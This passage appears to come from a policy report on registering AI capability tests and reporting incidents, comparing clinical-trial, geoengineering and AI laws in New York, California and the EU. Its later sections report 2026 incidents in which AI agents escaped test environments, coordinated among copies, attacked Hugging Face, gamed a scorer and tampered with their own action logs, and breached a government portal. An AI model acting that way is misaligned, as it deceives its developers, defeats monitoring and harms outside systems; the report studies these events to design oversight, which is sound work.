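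There is a case for the FDA's restraint, because many late sponsors are small academic teams with one or two trials, and a fine of more than $10,000 a day would soon exceed the cost of their research. A reminder may be enough for a sponsor that has forgotten. But Congress passed the law because of companies that stand to lose a profitable drug, and those companies can safely ignore a penalty that the agency has never used.

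### Genome editing, gene drives and the weather

Registries in other fields have weaker rules, and there is much less evidence about them.

The World Health Organization (WHO) created its Human Genome Editing Registry in 2019 to list clinical trials that alter people's DNA. According to the National Academies, the WHO takes its data from national registries that meet its standards. Scientists therefore register in their own country, and the deadline and any penalty depend on that country's law and on the journals. The WHO cannot punish anyone who fails to register. This arrangement avoids duplicate paperwork, but any gap in the national records also appears in the WHO's list. He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who announced the first gene-edited babies in November 2018, registered his study in China's trial registry only that month, long after implanting the embryos. An international list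 that copied his entry would have been too late to warn anyone. Readers of such a list also cannot tell how many trials are missing.

A gene drive is a genetic change that parents pass on to far more than the usual half of their offspring, so it can spread through a wild population, such as mosquitoes. Scientists have proposed a global registry of gene drive projects, partly because modified animals could cross a border before the neighbouring country had heard of the work. The registry is only a proposal, so it has no binding duty, deadline or penalty, and there is no compliance to measure.

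The nearest working model is the Biosafety Clearing-House, a database set up under a UN treaty on living genetically modified organisms. 171 countries must submit scientific and legal information to it within set time limits, according to *Advancing Public Climate Engineering Disclosure* (Gordon, Kumble and Livingston, 2018), a proposal from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. Because governments submit the information, projects they don't know about or prefer not to mention will be missing. The United States, a leading country in genetic modification research, never joined the treaty.

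American law has required reports on weather modification since 1971. Anyone who intends to change the atmosphere artificially, for instance by seeding clouds to produce rain, must notify the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, normally at least ten days before starting, and report again afterwards. A deliberate violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. However, no permit depends on the report, and the reports don't show how many operators failed to file. In clinical trials, by contrast, outsiders can count the missing results because the sponsor has already registered the trial and its completion date.

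### The registries proposed for solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering has no official registry of its own, although researchers have proposed one for years. The National Academies consider weather-modification reports a possible starting point for a federal registry, but these reports would cover only some outdoor experiments.

Gordon and colleagues wanted a public clearinghouse for all climate engineering, including techniques that remove carbon dioxide from the air. They compared three ways to fill it. Researchers could contribute voluntarily, as they do to a clearinghouse on nanotechnology. Governments could reward participation, as the US Department of Energy did between 1994 and 2009 by giving companies credit for the emission cuts they registered. Or governments could make disclosure compulsory.

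Gordon and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in each option. If entries are voluntary, somebody still has to search for the people who didn't register. Rewards may be too small to persuade a company that would have to reveal commercially valuable details. Compulsory disclosure would probably start in a few countries, which would leave gaps in coverage and let researchers move to countries that don't require it. They also left open who would run the database, how anyone would verify the entries, and whether the managers would need a researcher's permission to list a project.

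The National Academies proposed a system closer to the medical model in 2021. They suggested that funders and scientific publishers could require registration, and that countries could begin with national registries and connect them later. They also wanted the record to be maintained by an institution that people regard as impartial. Requirements from funders and publishers could work well for academic scientists, who need grants and publications, but would do little about privately funded companies such as Stardust and Make Sunsets.

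In 2026 four organisations, including the American Geophysical Union, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering (DSG), were developing a voluntary platform with a public registry for solar geoengineering research. *The Solar Geoengineering Research Governance Platform*, published by DSG, lists what researchers would disclose: their purpose and methods, funding, conflicts of interest, plans for consulting the public, and commitments to share data. The site would keep earlier versions of each entry so that readers could see what had changed. The British government's research agency ARIA, the largest public funder in the field, is working towards becoming the first institution to adopt the platform's rules.

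In *The Case for a Solar Geoengineering Research Governance Platform*, Thompson (2026), DSG's managing director, expects a pilot of the disclosure site by 2027 and a working international system by 2030. The platform will have no power to authorise or veto research, so its only sanction will be to withhold its endorsement. DSG acknowledges this kind of weakness in *Governance Analogies from High-Risk Technologies*, which says that voluntary measures such as research registries are quick to adopt but lack enforcement. If ARIA made registration a condition of its grants, the platform would have some leverage over the scientists ARIA funds.

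### When registries work

Researchers register most reliably when somebody can refuse them something they need. Medical journals had that power because academic scientists build their careers on publications. The journals required registration before the first patient enrolled, so a scientist who forgot could not fix the mistake later. Even scientists who weren't sure they wanted to publish therefore had reason to register early. But a company with a disappointing result may not want to publish it, so the journals could never make the company report it.

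The FDA can refuse companies permission to sell a drug, which is much more valuable to them. RAPS's *Study*, a July 2026 report by a society for regulatory professionals, describes research on the further trials that the FDA requests when it approves a drug. Companies had completed the requested work for nearly nine out of ten drugs and made the vast majority of the results public. This count is by drug and ignores lateness, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures for the 2007 law. Still, it suggests that companies take reporting more seriously when it is part of their dealings with a regulator whose approval they need. That may help explain why they report ordinary trials on time more often than universities do, although they also have more staff for the paperwork.

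A registry also has to record exactly what researchers commit to before they know the results. An entry that says only that a trial will study "heart health" would let the team choose almost any outcome later. Someone therefore has to check that entries are specific, and the registry has to keep the old versions.

The scope has to be equally clear. Sponsors and critics disputed for ten years which trials the 2007 law covered, and nobody could calculate a reliable compliance rate in that time. The 2017 regulations solved much of this by tying coverage to particular fields in the registry. They also hold sponsors responsible for the accuracy of their entries, so a company can't escape the deadline by leaving a wrong completion date in the registry.

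Once the record is public, people outside the government can do some of the checking. In *How to Get All Trials Reported*, Goldacre (2015) argued for audits that show which results are missing and for holding individuals accountable. His group at Oxford later built a tool for such audits, and the Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* was still listing overdue trials by sponsor in November 2026. The share of trials reported on time stayed flat for more than a year after the tool went online. Public embarrassment therefore has limits, and an audit probably needs a regulator who will act on what it finds.

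### Whether a registry legitimises what it lists

Some critics worry that listing a controversial activity makes it look normal. A project with an official number and a public page can seem to have been vetted, and politicians may feel less need to decide whether to allow it. Medicine offers some support for this worry. Clinics that charge patients for unproven stem-cell treatments have listed those treatments as studies on ClinicalTrials.gov, where a patient can easily mistake a listing for approval.

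The planned geoengineering platform is more open to criticism. It aims to make well-governed research easier to conduct, and Thompson describes adoption as "a public signal of credibility". He also says the platform has no place for people who would reject the research however well it was governed. This position is coherent for an organisation that wants the research to proceed responsibly. But someone who favours a ban could fairly say that a registry run on these terms takes a side, and that joining it would mean conceding the main question.

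The objection is weaker against a registry that everyone has to enter, because an entry then doesn't indicate merit. It is weaker still when outsiders compile the list. SRM360, for example, labels Make Sunsets' launches "non-scientific", which is hardly an endorsement. Clinical registration has also been of little benefit to sponsors, because critics could use it to identify the results that sponsors had failed to publish.

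A registry can reduce the risk of false legitimacy if every entry shows whether anyone has approved the project, cancelled and rejected projects stay on the list, and people with no stake in the research manage the registry. These measures will not satisfy critics who think the research should stop, but even a government that banned outdoor experiments would need to know who was preparing one, and a compulsory register of the remaining laboratory work would help it find out.

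## Registering an AI capability test before it runs

A law can require an AI company to register itself, its models, its training runs or its tests. Registering the company gives the authorities a name and a contact. Registering a model gives them a description of a product, and registering a training run gives them advance notice of a new one. Only registering a test would show them what a model is about to attempt, and with which safeguards and connections. Inspectors need those facts to check containment before the test starts, and outsiders need some of them to compare the results with the plan. Current law covers companies and models better than training runs, and it covers hardly any capability tests.

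### New York's portal for developers

On 10 November 2026, New York opened an online portal where large AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic must register by 1 January 2027, the day the RAISE Act takes effect. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), an office called DIGIT in the state's Department of Financial Services will supervise them.

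The duty falls on "large frontier developers". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines these as companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A new laboratory with billions in investment but no revenue would not have to register, however capable its model.

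Under the registration section of the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), covered companies may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, so they have to register even if nobody outside the company can use the model. The statement gives the company's names, its main address and New York offices, its large owners, and three contacts for officials. The company renews it every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially. DIGIT publishes a list of registered developers without the contact details.

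None of these items describes a model or a test. Kwon and Casper note that New York's registration identifies developers but not their internal systems, and that California has no registration. DIGIT may be able to ask for more, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". But the items the statute lists all concern the company's identity, so a developer could reasonably object if DIGIT used that phrase to demand test plans.

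The quarterly summaries of risks from internal use come closer to covering what a test examines, but they arrive late. DIGIT's department currently wants them within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. DIGIT might not hear of a test run on 2 January until the end of April, and then only if the test had affected the company's risk assessment. The final text of the Act follows California in not counting access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model as deployment, so a developer can hand a model to a testing firm without publishing a transparency report.

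### The European notice for large models

The EU's duty to notify applies to a model and can begin during training. A developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of its general-purpose model reaching the threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that the model will reach it, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The developer can argue in the same notice that the model does not belong in the category. The Commission can also place a model in the category on its own initiative, and the developer must then wait six months and bring new evidence before asking for a reassessment.

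Recital 112 of the Act, in the copy published by Mishcon de Reya, attributes this early notice to the way developers plan training. They reserve computing power long before they use it, so they can usually tell in advance whether a model will cross the threshold. For example, a company that books enough computers to perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations over 100 days will pass the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations on the second day, but it knows this when it approves the plan. Its two-week notice period should therefore start at about the time of approval, which could be months before there is a finished model to test.

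This makes the notice the closest thing in current law to registering a training run. The Commission learns that a powerful model is coming and can start asking questions. But the notice is used to classify the model, and the developer does not have to list the tests it plans. Once the model is in the category, the company can run any number of cyber tests without sending another notice under Article 52.

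### Europe's register of real-world tests

Article 60 of the AI Act requires companies to register tests, but only tests of high-risk systems in real-world conditions. In the version adopted in 2024, a company sends a test plan to the national authority and may begin if the authority approves it or does not answer within 30 days. The company also enters the test in an EU database under a unique identification number, with the names of those involved, a short description of the system and a summary of the plan. If it later suspends or ends the test, it adds that to the entry. By default, only the authorities and the Commission can read these entries.

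At first, this route was open only to systems that count as high-risk because of what people use them for, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The amendments of July 2026 widened it, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* dates the new provisions from 2 August 2026. A company planning such a test should therefore take the conditions from the amended Article 60 rather than older guides.

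The wider route still covers only high-risk systems, and a general-purpose model does not count as high-risk merely because it is dangerous. The amendments also kept the exemption for research and testing before a product reaches the market, as Osborne Clarke (2026), another law firm, shows in a marked-up copy of the Act. A developer who tests whether a model can break into computers has nothing to register under Article 60 if the test runs in a sealed environment. The same test with internet access might also escape registration, because the meaning of "real-world testing" is disputed.

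### The American reporting order of 2023

The United States briefly had a reporting duty that covered more of these steps. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act to make companies report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to tell the Department of Commerce about current and planned training, who held the model weights and how they were protected, and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too.

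The order therefore required companies to give advance notice of training but to report only the results of tests. In September 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed regulations that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finished them when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A president can cancel an executive order with a signature, so companies had little reason to build lasting procedures around this one. Registration duties written into statutes, like New York's, are harder to remove.

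### A registry of models

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that national governments keep a central database of frontier models. Developers would register each model before public deployment and check the entry twice a year. The entry would include the model's size, its training data and computing power, a general description of its design, the security of its main components, how the developer monitors it after release, and how the developer tested it and the results.

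McKernon and colleagues tried to keep the burden small. Their registry would require no licence and set no compulsory safety standard, and it would mostly collect information that developers already have. A company could register models as families and keep full details only for the most capable members. The threshold would be high enough to exclude models that existed in September 2024. Governments would run the registry themselves and could fine a company a share of its turnover. Businesses that use a frontier model would have to verify that it was registered.

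Requiring customers to check that a model is registered gives its developer a commercial reason to register it. But this incentive works only for models that have customers, and registration before public deployment comes too late to cover earlier internal use. Developers would also submit test results but not test plans, so a company could leave out a test that went badly and nobody could tell from the registry that it had been run.

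One comparison that McKernon and colleagues draw fits the registration of tests better than the registration of models. Under the American programme for dangerous germs and toxins, an organisation registers which of the listed substances it will handle, who will have access and how it will keep them secure. Officials inspect the site to confirm the information and run background checks on key staff. The registration describes the work and where it happens, and a regulator would need the same information about a capability test.

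| Scheme | Developer | Model | Training run | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York portal | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU threshold notice | Named in the notice | Yes | Partly, because the notice can fall due before training ends | No |
| EU Article 60 | Named in the entry | High-risk systems only | No | Real-world tests of high-risk systems |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Yes | Yes | Yes, including planned training | Results only |
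| McKernon and colleagues' proposal | Yes | Yes, before public deployment | Details afterwards | Results only |

Apart from the disputed case under Article 60, none of these schemes would give an authority the plan for a dangerous-capability test before the test ran. Machine-learning researchers have tried registering ordinary experiments on a small scale. For a 2020 NeurIPS conference workshop, reviewers judged papers on their experimental plans before the authors had any results. That helps reduce selective reporting, but a registry for dangerous capabilities would also have to deal with containment.

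### What should trigger an entry

The trigger for registration should depend on facts that the staff can't easily be wrong about. A trigger based on internet access would have missed most of the accidents of 2026, because the testers thought their environments were closed. A test should require an entry if its instructions ask a frontier model to do something on a published list, such as breaking into computers, copying itself or getting around monitoring. It should also require one if a frontier model can run code or use other tools while its safeguards are off or weakened.

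Neither fact depends on whether the company calls the work a test. OpenAI's agents first exchanged messages in May during a training run, which a rule limited to evaluations would not have covered. The set-up trigger would also apply to engineers who aren't testing anything but use a model without safeguards for their daily coding. A regulator would probably want to know about this use, and one standing entry could cover it. If a model only answers questions and has no tools, a short form without the containment details would be enough. Outsiders could still use it to check whether the developer reported the result it had promised to report.

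The duty to register a test should fall on whoever runs the model as well as on the developer. The Paypers reports that New York's governor has launched a centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems independently. The RAISE Act exempts accredited New York colleges to the extent that they do academic research, so a test registry added to that Act might not cover the state's own centre. The UK AI Security Institute's test runs with live internet access show that public-sector testers can endanger outsiders too.

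### One entry for each test plan

Anthropic had to review 141,006 runs to find its incidents. Registering that many runs separately, at five minutes each, would take about 11,750 hours, or six to seven years of one person's work, and no regulator would read the result. But a single entry for "cyber evaluations in 2027" would hide every important difference between the tests.

A test plan is a practical unit to register. Each plan would cover one model, one environment and one question over a limited period, with a maximum number of runs and of model copies working at once. Testers could run anything within those limits without filing again. A company that repeats a standard test on every new version of a model could register the procedure once and then add a line for each version.

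Using a common facility number for each test environment would take little effort and have large benefits. Anthropic, Google and Meta all had accidents in environments that Irregular had built. If their entries had shared a facility number, a regulator who heard from Anthropic in late July could have found the other customers with one search and told them to stop.

### What the entry contains and who can read it

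The entry should specify how the developer will measure the model's success. An AI developer may prefer a low score on a dangerous ability, because a high one means expensive safeguards or a delayed launch, whereas in medicine the temptation is to find a positive result. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 10 per cent of its attempts. Given 10 independent attempts, the probability that it gets in at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Both figures are correct, so a developer that has not committed to one can publish whichever suits it. The entry should therefore state the number of attempts, the tools and computing power allowed for each attempt, and the score that would change the company's decision.

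Different readers need different parts of the registration. The public needs to know that a test exists, who is running it, what kind of ability it covers and when the results are due. The regulator also needs to know which safeguards will be removed, how the network is designed, what conditions will stop the test and the names of those responsible. Almost nobody needs the tasks or their solutions, which the developer can keep in a sealed file.

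A test registry could copy New York's rules for redacted documents. Developers there may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must keep the full version for five years and, as far as they safely can, describe what kind of information they removed and why. This lets an official ask for the missing part later.

### Deadlines and updates

For a contained test, the developer should file before the first run and be allowed to start once the registry confirms receipt. A test with live internet access needs a specific permit, or must fit the conditions of a general one, so the regulator needs time to read the plan. The 30 days in the original Article 60 would be long for AI developers, who can produce several new versions of a model in a month. Five working days would be more realistic if the regulator has qualified staff. In an emergency, such as an attack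 by a released model, testers should be able to start at once and file within a day.

The developer should update the entry before continuing if it changes the model, the safeguards, the tools, the network connections, the operator, the person in charge, or any limit on time or number of copies. Corrections to names and typos can wait. Like the research exemption, the entry should lapse if an agent gets outside its limits, and the developer should have to file a new version before restarting.

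Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to file a new version of the entry before resuming its cyber evaluations on 7 July 2026, and to state on the form whether any agent had exceeded its limits in earlier runs. If the form had also required the leaders to ask the security and training teams about this, they would probably have learned of the agents' message board before the restart.

### A complete entry

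The entry below is for a test by a developer, Marlpit AI, in an environment belonging to a testing firm, Cottam Range. Both companies are invented. The hazard classes run from 1 to 4, as they do in genetic engineering.

| Field | Entry | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Number and version | 2027-0031, version 1, filed 15 January 2027 | Public |
| Developer and operator | Marlpit AI; Cottam Range, facility 12 | Public, except the facility number |
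| Model | Marlpit 4, unreleased, copy of 8 January 2027 | Regulator; public after release or 12 months |
| Ability tested | Breaking into company networks without human help | Public |
| Decision that depends on it | Whether the current misuse filters are strong enough for release | Regulator |
| Hazard rating | Class 3. The previous model took over 2 of the 40 networks, this one is probably stronger, and its safeguards are off | Class public; reasons for the regulator |
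| Safeguards removed | Refusal training and misuse filters. Monitoring stays on | Regulator |
| Network access | None. Software comes from a fixed copy on local disks. Two separate barriers block outside traffic | "No outside access" public; design for the regulator |
| Independent check | On 13 January an engineer from outside both teams tried every known path out and found none open | Date public; findings for the regulator |
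| Earlier breaches | None known. Security and training teams asked on 14 January | Regulator |
| Instructions on scope | The model may use only the machines listed. It must not contact people or other copies. It may report that it is stuck | Regulator |
| Size | 40 networks, 25 attempts each, so 1,000 runs, plus up to 100 repeats after technical faults. At most 50 copies at once and 8 hours a run | Regulator |
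| Main measure | Number of networks the model takes over in at least one of 25 attempts. Share of successful attempts also reported | Public after the test |
| Score that changes the decision | 4 networks or more: no release until stronger filters pass a new test | Regulator; public with the results |
| Stopping conditions | Any outside contact, any message between copies, control of Cottam's own software, or one minute without monitoring. All runs pause automatically | Regulator |
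| Responsible person | Helen Marsh, head of evaluations. The shift leader at either firm can stop the test alone | Role public; names for the regulator |
| Approval of a restart | Tomasz Wilk, head of security, who has no bonus tied to the launch | Regulator |
| Dates | 18 January to 12 February 2027 | Public |
| Planned report | Full results to the regulator and a public summary by 12 March 2027, whatever the outcome | Public |
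| Sealed file | Network designs, tasks and solutions, with a 64-character fingerprint | Fingerprint public; file stays with Marlpit |

A developer who has planned the test properly already has nearly all of this information, so filling in the form should take hours, not weeks. An inspector can check many of the fields against computer logs, including the number of runs, the dates and the network settings. The hazard rating is less certain because Marlpit bases it on an older model. If the new model turns out to be far stronger, the rating will have been too low. If it seized control of 30 of the 40 networks in the first week, for example, it would be sensible for Marlpit to pause the test and file again as class 4.

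Suppose that on 26 January the testers want to let the agents download tools. The test's purpose is the same, but the entry no longer describes its connections accurately. Marlpit would have to stop the test, apply for a permit to connect and file a second version of the entry. Readers could then compare the two versions and see that some runs were done under different conditions.

### Objections to a test registry

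Evaluators worry that a registry would spoil their tests. Leaked tasks could end up in training data, and a model might then score well because it had memorized the answers. A model with internet access might also find the public entry and infer that it was being tested. These are good reasons to keep tasks and solutions out of the registry altogether. A description such as "40 simulated company networks" would help a model very little. If a test involves internet access, the registry could wait until the test ends to publish the public part of the entry.

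Developers would object that entries reveal trade secrets. A rival could learn that a new model existed, guess its launch date and see which abilities the developer took seriously. This is a strong argument against publishing the whole entry immediately, but a weak one against showing it to a regulator, since developers already share unreleased models with outside testing firms. Europe's register of real-world tests keeps entries confidential by default, which prevents outsiders from checking the plan. A better compromise would be to publish entries at a fixed point, such as the model's release or 12 months after the test.

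An entry could also help attackers. Anyone who knew that Cottam Range would be running a model without safeguards during a particular fortnight would know when and where to try to steal it. Hiding the model's name and the facility from the public reduces this risk, but the regulator's own database would still list the most attractive targets in the industry. The registry should therefore hold as little as it can. It should record that two barriers exist and outline how they work, but leave out the passwords and the full network map. A government that can't protect even this limited information shouldn't build the database.

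Delay is a fair objection to a licence but a weaker one to a registry, because Marlpit can file on a Friday and start on Monday. Only tests with an outside connection would have to wait, and the rule is meant to impose some delay on those. Smaller testers would find the paperwork harder than Anthropic or Google would, and if it discouraged them, developers would face less independent scrutiny. The developer could instead file for an outside tester, who would confirm the facts. This would shift most of the work to the richer party.

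Box-ticking is harder to prevent. Staff in a hurry would copy last month's entry and change the date, and an office with too few experts would accept it. Many sponsors of medical trials still miss their legal reporting deadlines. Asking for facts that logs can confirm makes careless entries easier to catch. New York charges large developers for the cost of running DIGIT, so a similar office could in principle afford specialists. But if nobody reads the entries before the tests begin, a registry will only help investigators afterwards, by showing which environment each company used and who approved it.

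### Sealed entries with a public time stamp

A developer can publicly commit to a plan without revealing it by publishing a fingerprint of the file that contains it. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces one of 64 characters. Changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint.

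Marlpit would write down its tasks, solutions and scoring rules, add a long random number to the file, and calculate the fingerprint. The registry would publish the fingerprint with the date. Without the random number, outsiders could guess a short plan, hash their guess and check it against the published fingerprint. After the test, Marlpit would give the file to an auditor, who would repeat the calculation. If the fingerprints matched, the auditor would know that Marlpit had not altered the file since the published date. The registry would never hold the tasks, so nobody could steal them from it.

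The fingerprint shows that a particular file existed by a particular time, but not that its contents are true, that the test began afterwards, or that the testers followed the plan. A developer could seal five different scoring rules and later reveal the one that gave the most convenient score. Requiring one sealed file per numbered entry, and publishing the number of entries each developer has filed, would make this harder. A developer might also refuse to open the file after a bad result, so the law would have to give auditors the right to demand that it be opened.

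A regulator who receives only the 64-character hash of a sealed file can't tell whether the model will have internet access or who can switch it off. The regulator has to be able to read these containment details before the first run. Sealing suits the tasks and the scoring rules, which nobody needs to see until the test is over.

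## Reporting results and incidents

Registering a test plan is of little use if nobody learns what happened in the test. Developers publish test results, usually in a system card. They also send regulators confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and notify somebody when a model has caused harm or got out of control. Readers of these reports need different things. An outside researcher wants enough detail to judge whether a result supports the developer's conclusion. A regulator may need facts that would help a thief if they became public. A company whose server an agent has entered needs a warning the same day, even if the developer is still working out how it happened.

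### What readers should be able to check in a system card

Suppose a developer writes in a system card that its model failed all ten attempts to break into a test network. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail ten times in a row in about 6 per cent of cases (0.75¹⁰). Ten failures therefore offer little reassurance if an attacker could try hundreds of times. Readers also can't tell from the developer's statement whether the model lacked the skill, refused the task or had no suitable tools.

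To interpret a test result, readers need to know what the test measured, which safeguards the testers had switched off, how hard they tried to draw out the ability, and what they left untested. Drawing out an ability, which evaluators call elicitation, includes writing better instructions, supplying tools, allowing more attempts or more time to reason, and training the model on similar tasks. If the testers made little effort to do this, a low score may reflect their lack of effort more than the model's ability.

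In 2025, researchers published STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities. Under STREAM, developers explain which threat a test is relevant to, how they built and scored it, which model version and safeguards they used, how they elicited the model's abilities, how well people do on the same tasks, and how the result affected their conclusion about the risk. Most of these items would suit cyber tests equally well.

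Developers' reports on the incidents of 2026 show why such details matter. Anthropic explained that its models had run without the misuse filters and monitoring that customers get, but had kept their safety training. A reader can infer that a helpful-only version might have behaved worse. OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had been able to reason for far longer than its products allow, but it left out the instructions it had given them, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Because companies can use ExploitGym's standard instructions or write their own, outsiders can't judge how far OpenAI's instructions contributed to the attack without seeing the wording.

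Readers have the most trouble noticing what a developer did not test. OpenAI handled this well in the GPT-4 system card, which disclosed that ARC could not fine-tune the model for its tasks and did not test the final version. But a developer who lists such gaps can look more careless than one who omits them. A standard form would reduce this disadvantage, because any developer who skipped a test would have to leave a visible blank.

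### What the law requires developers to publish

California and New York require much less than STREAM. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, the transparency report consists mostly of product information: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under their own safety framework. They may put this in a system card. New York's list is almost identical.

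A large developer could probably comply with a few paragraphs stating that it had tested the model's hacking ability, found the risk acceptable and involved two outside firms. It would not have to give the number of attempts, the tools or the safeguards. Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover a card that described a half-hearted test as thorough. But the prohibition doesn't apply to good-faith statements that are reasonable in the circumstances, and it would be hard to use against a developer who wrote very little.

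These reports are also required only for released models, so a model that stays inside the company never needs one. This gap matters because unreleased models took part in all three of the best-documented incidents of 2026: the attack on Hugging Face, the break-ins during Anthropic's tests, and an intrusion into an Australian government portal.

The European Model Report has the same limitation, because developers owe it only when they place a model on the market. Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice write this report for the AI Office, describing the model, their assessment of its systemic risks, their safeguards and their reasons for considering the risks acceptable. It is much more detailed than an American transparency report. For a purely internal model, Kwon and Casper write, the main document is the developer's safety and security framework, which describes the company's general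 procedures and contains no results for a particular model. If the Commission's reading of Recital 97 prevails, some internal models would count as placed on the market and would need a Model Report.

Lawmakers could require developers to report on every capability test above a certain hazard class by a fixed time after the test. The registered plan would already contain most of the information, and developers could keep the public version of the report short until they released the model.

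### The quarterly summaries

Large frontier developers must give authorities in California and New York confidential summaries of risks from internal use, and these partly fill the gap. In California, the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, which may show them only to staff with a specific need to know. Both states exempt them from public-records requests.

The two laws differ in who controls the timetable. A Californian developer can replace the three-month interval with another "reasonable schedule" by informing the office in writing. If the developer decided to report once a year, the office would have to argue that this was unreasonable. In New York, the developer has to request a different schedule and get the office's agreement.

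The definition of catastrophic risk further limits what the summaries cover. In both states it means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by helping someone make weapons of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. A developer could conclude that an agent that read a few files on someone else's server poses no such risk, and leave the episode out. The summaries can still show how a company's view of its most dangerous models changes over time, but a regulator who wants to hear about smaller accidents has to rely on incident reports.

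### What counts as a reportable incident

California and New York use the same four-part definition of a critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

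Only the last part of the definition can apply to an event that has harmed nobody. If someone stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft under this definition until it led to an injury or a catastrophe.

The EU AI Act also defines a serious incident mainly by its consequences: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice adds a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which may include cyberattacks by a model and theft of its weights. Kwon and Casper note that European incident reporting applies throughout a model's life, so, unlike the Model Report, it does not depend on release.

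### Deadlines and what starts the clock

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, developers in New York have 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. This wording makes it harder for a company to delay the deadline by postponing a formal decision. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering the risk.

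The EU Code requires developers to submit a first report within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

The table applies the ordinary deadlines to the 2026 incidents, assuming each was reportable. New York's column is hypothetical even for reportable incidents, because the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

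| Incident | Developer knew by | New York (72 hours) | EU Code (5 days) | California (15 days) | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cyber tests | 24 July | 27 July | 29 July | 8 August | Sent notices to the organisations on 27 July; published on 30 July |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 20 July | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August | Published on 21 July |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 12 August | 15 August | 17 August | 27 August | Emailed the agency on 10 September |

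Anthropic and OpenAI acted quickly in July by the standard of these deadlines, but a blog post or a message to a victim would not have met the reporting requirements, because reports have to go to the authorities. California and New York keep incident reports confidential, so the public can't check whether a company filed one.

### Whether the incidents were reportable

On the facts Anthropic has published, its three incidents were not reportable in California. Nobody died or was injured, and the known damage is far below $1 billion. The models did not deceive Anthropic either, since they reached the internet through a connection left open by mistake.

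The attack on Hugging Face is a closer case. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, told Forlini that soon after the agents found one another, they worked out how to produce an answer for any task. The agents then spent nearly all their effort convincing the automated scorer that they had obtained the answers legitimately, which included a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions. A regulator could reasonably call this deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring. The exception for evaluations probably would not apply, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not the deception of OpenAI.

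OpenAI could reply that a scorer marks answers and is not a safety control. It could also deny that the episode demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe, since the damage was limited. The second argument is weak because some 700 agents jointly attacked a real company, but the statute doesn't specify how much extra risk is enough. The regulator would also have to show that the models were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. On balance, the incident probably met the definition.

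If so, the starting date matters. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible, but its staff had already investigated an alert on 27 June. If the alert counted as a reportable discovery, the Californian deadline would have been 12 July, in the middle of the attack. New York's 72 hours would have ended on 30 June, a week before OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations. The June date is much less certain, because staff may not have known enough then to suspect deception. But an authority that heard about the alert in June could have asked what had changed before the restart.

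The Medicare case falls outside the Californian definition on the known facts. The agent got around the Australian government's barriers, not OpenAI's, and nothing published so far suggests that it deceived OpenAI or that anyone was hurt. Reporting the case to California would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia, because neither state law gives the owner of an affected system a right to a warning.

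Under the EU Code, whether a breach must be reported depends mainly on how serious it was. Hugging Face's was probably serious enough, because the agents ran code on its production servers. The case is less clear for Anthropic's, and weakest for the Medicare portal. The AI Office would also have to show that the incident fell within the EU's jurisdiction.

New York's shorter deadline would have changed little for Anthropic or in the Medicare case, because New York defines an incident the same way California does. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, concludes that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

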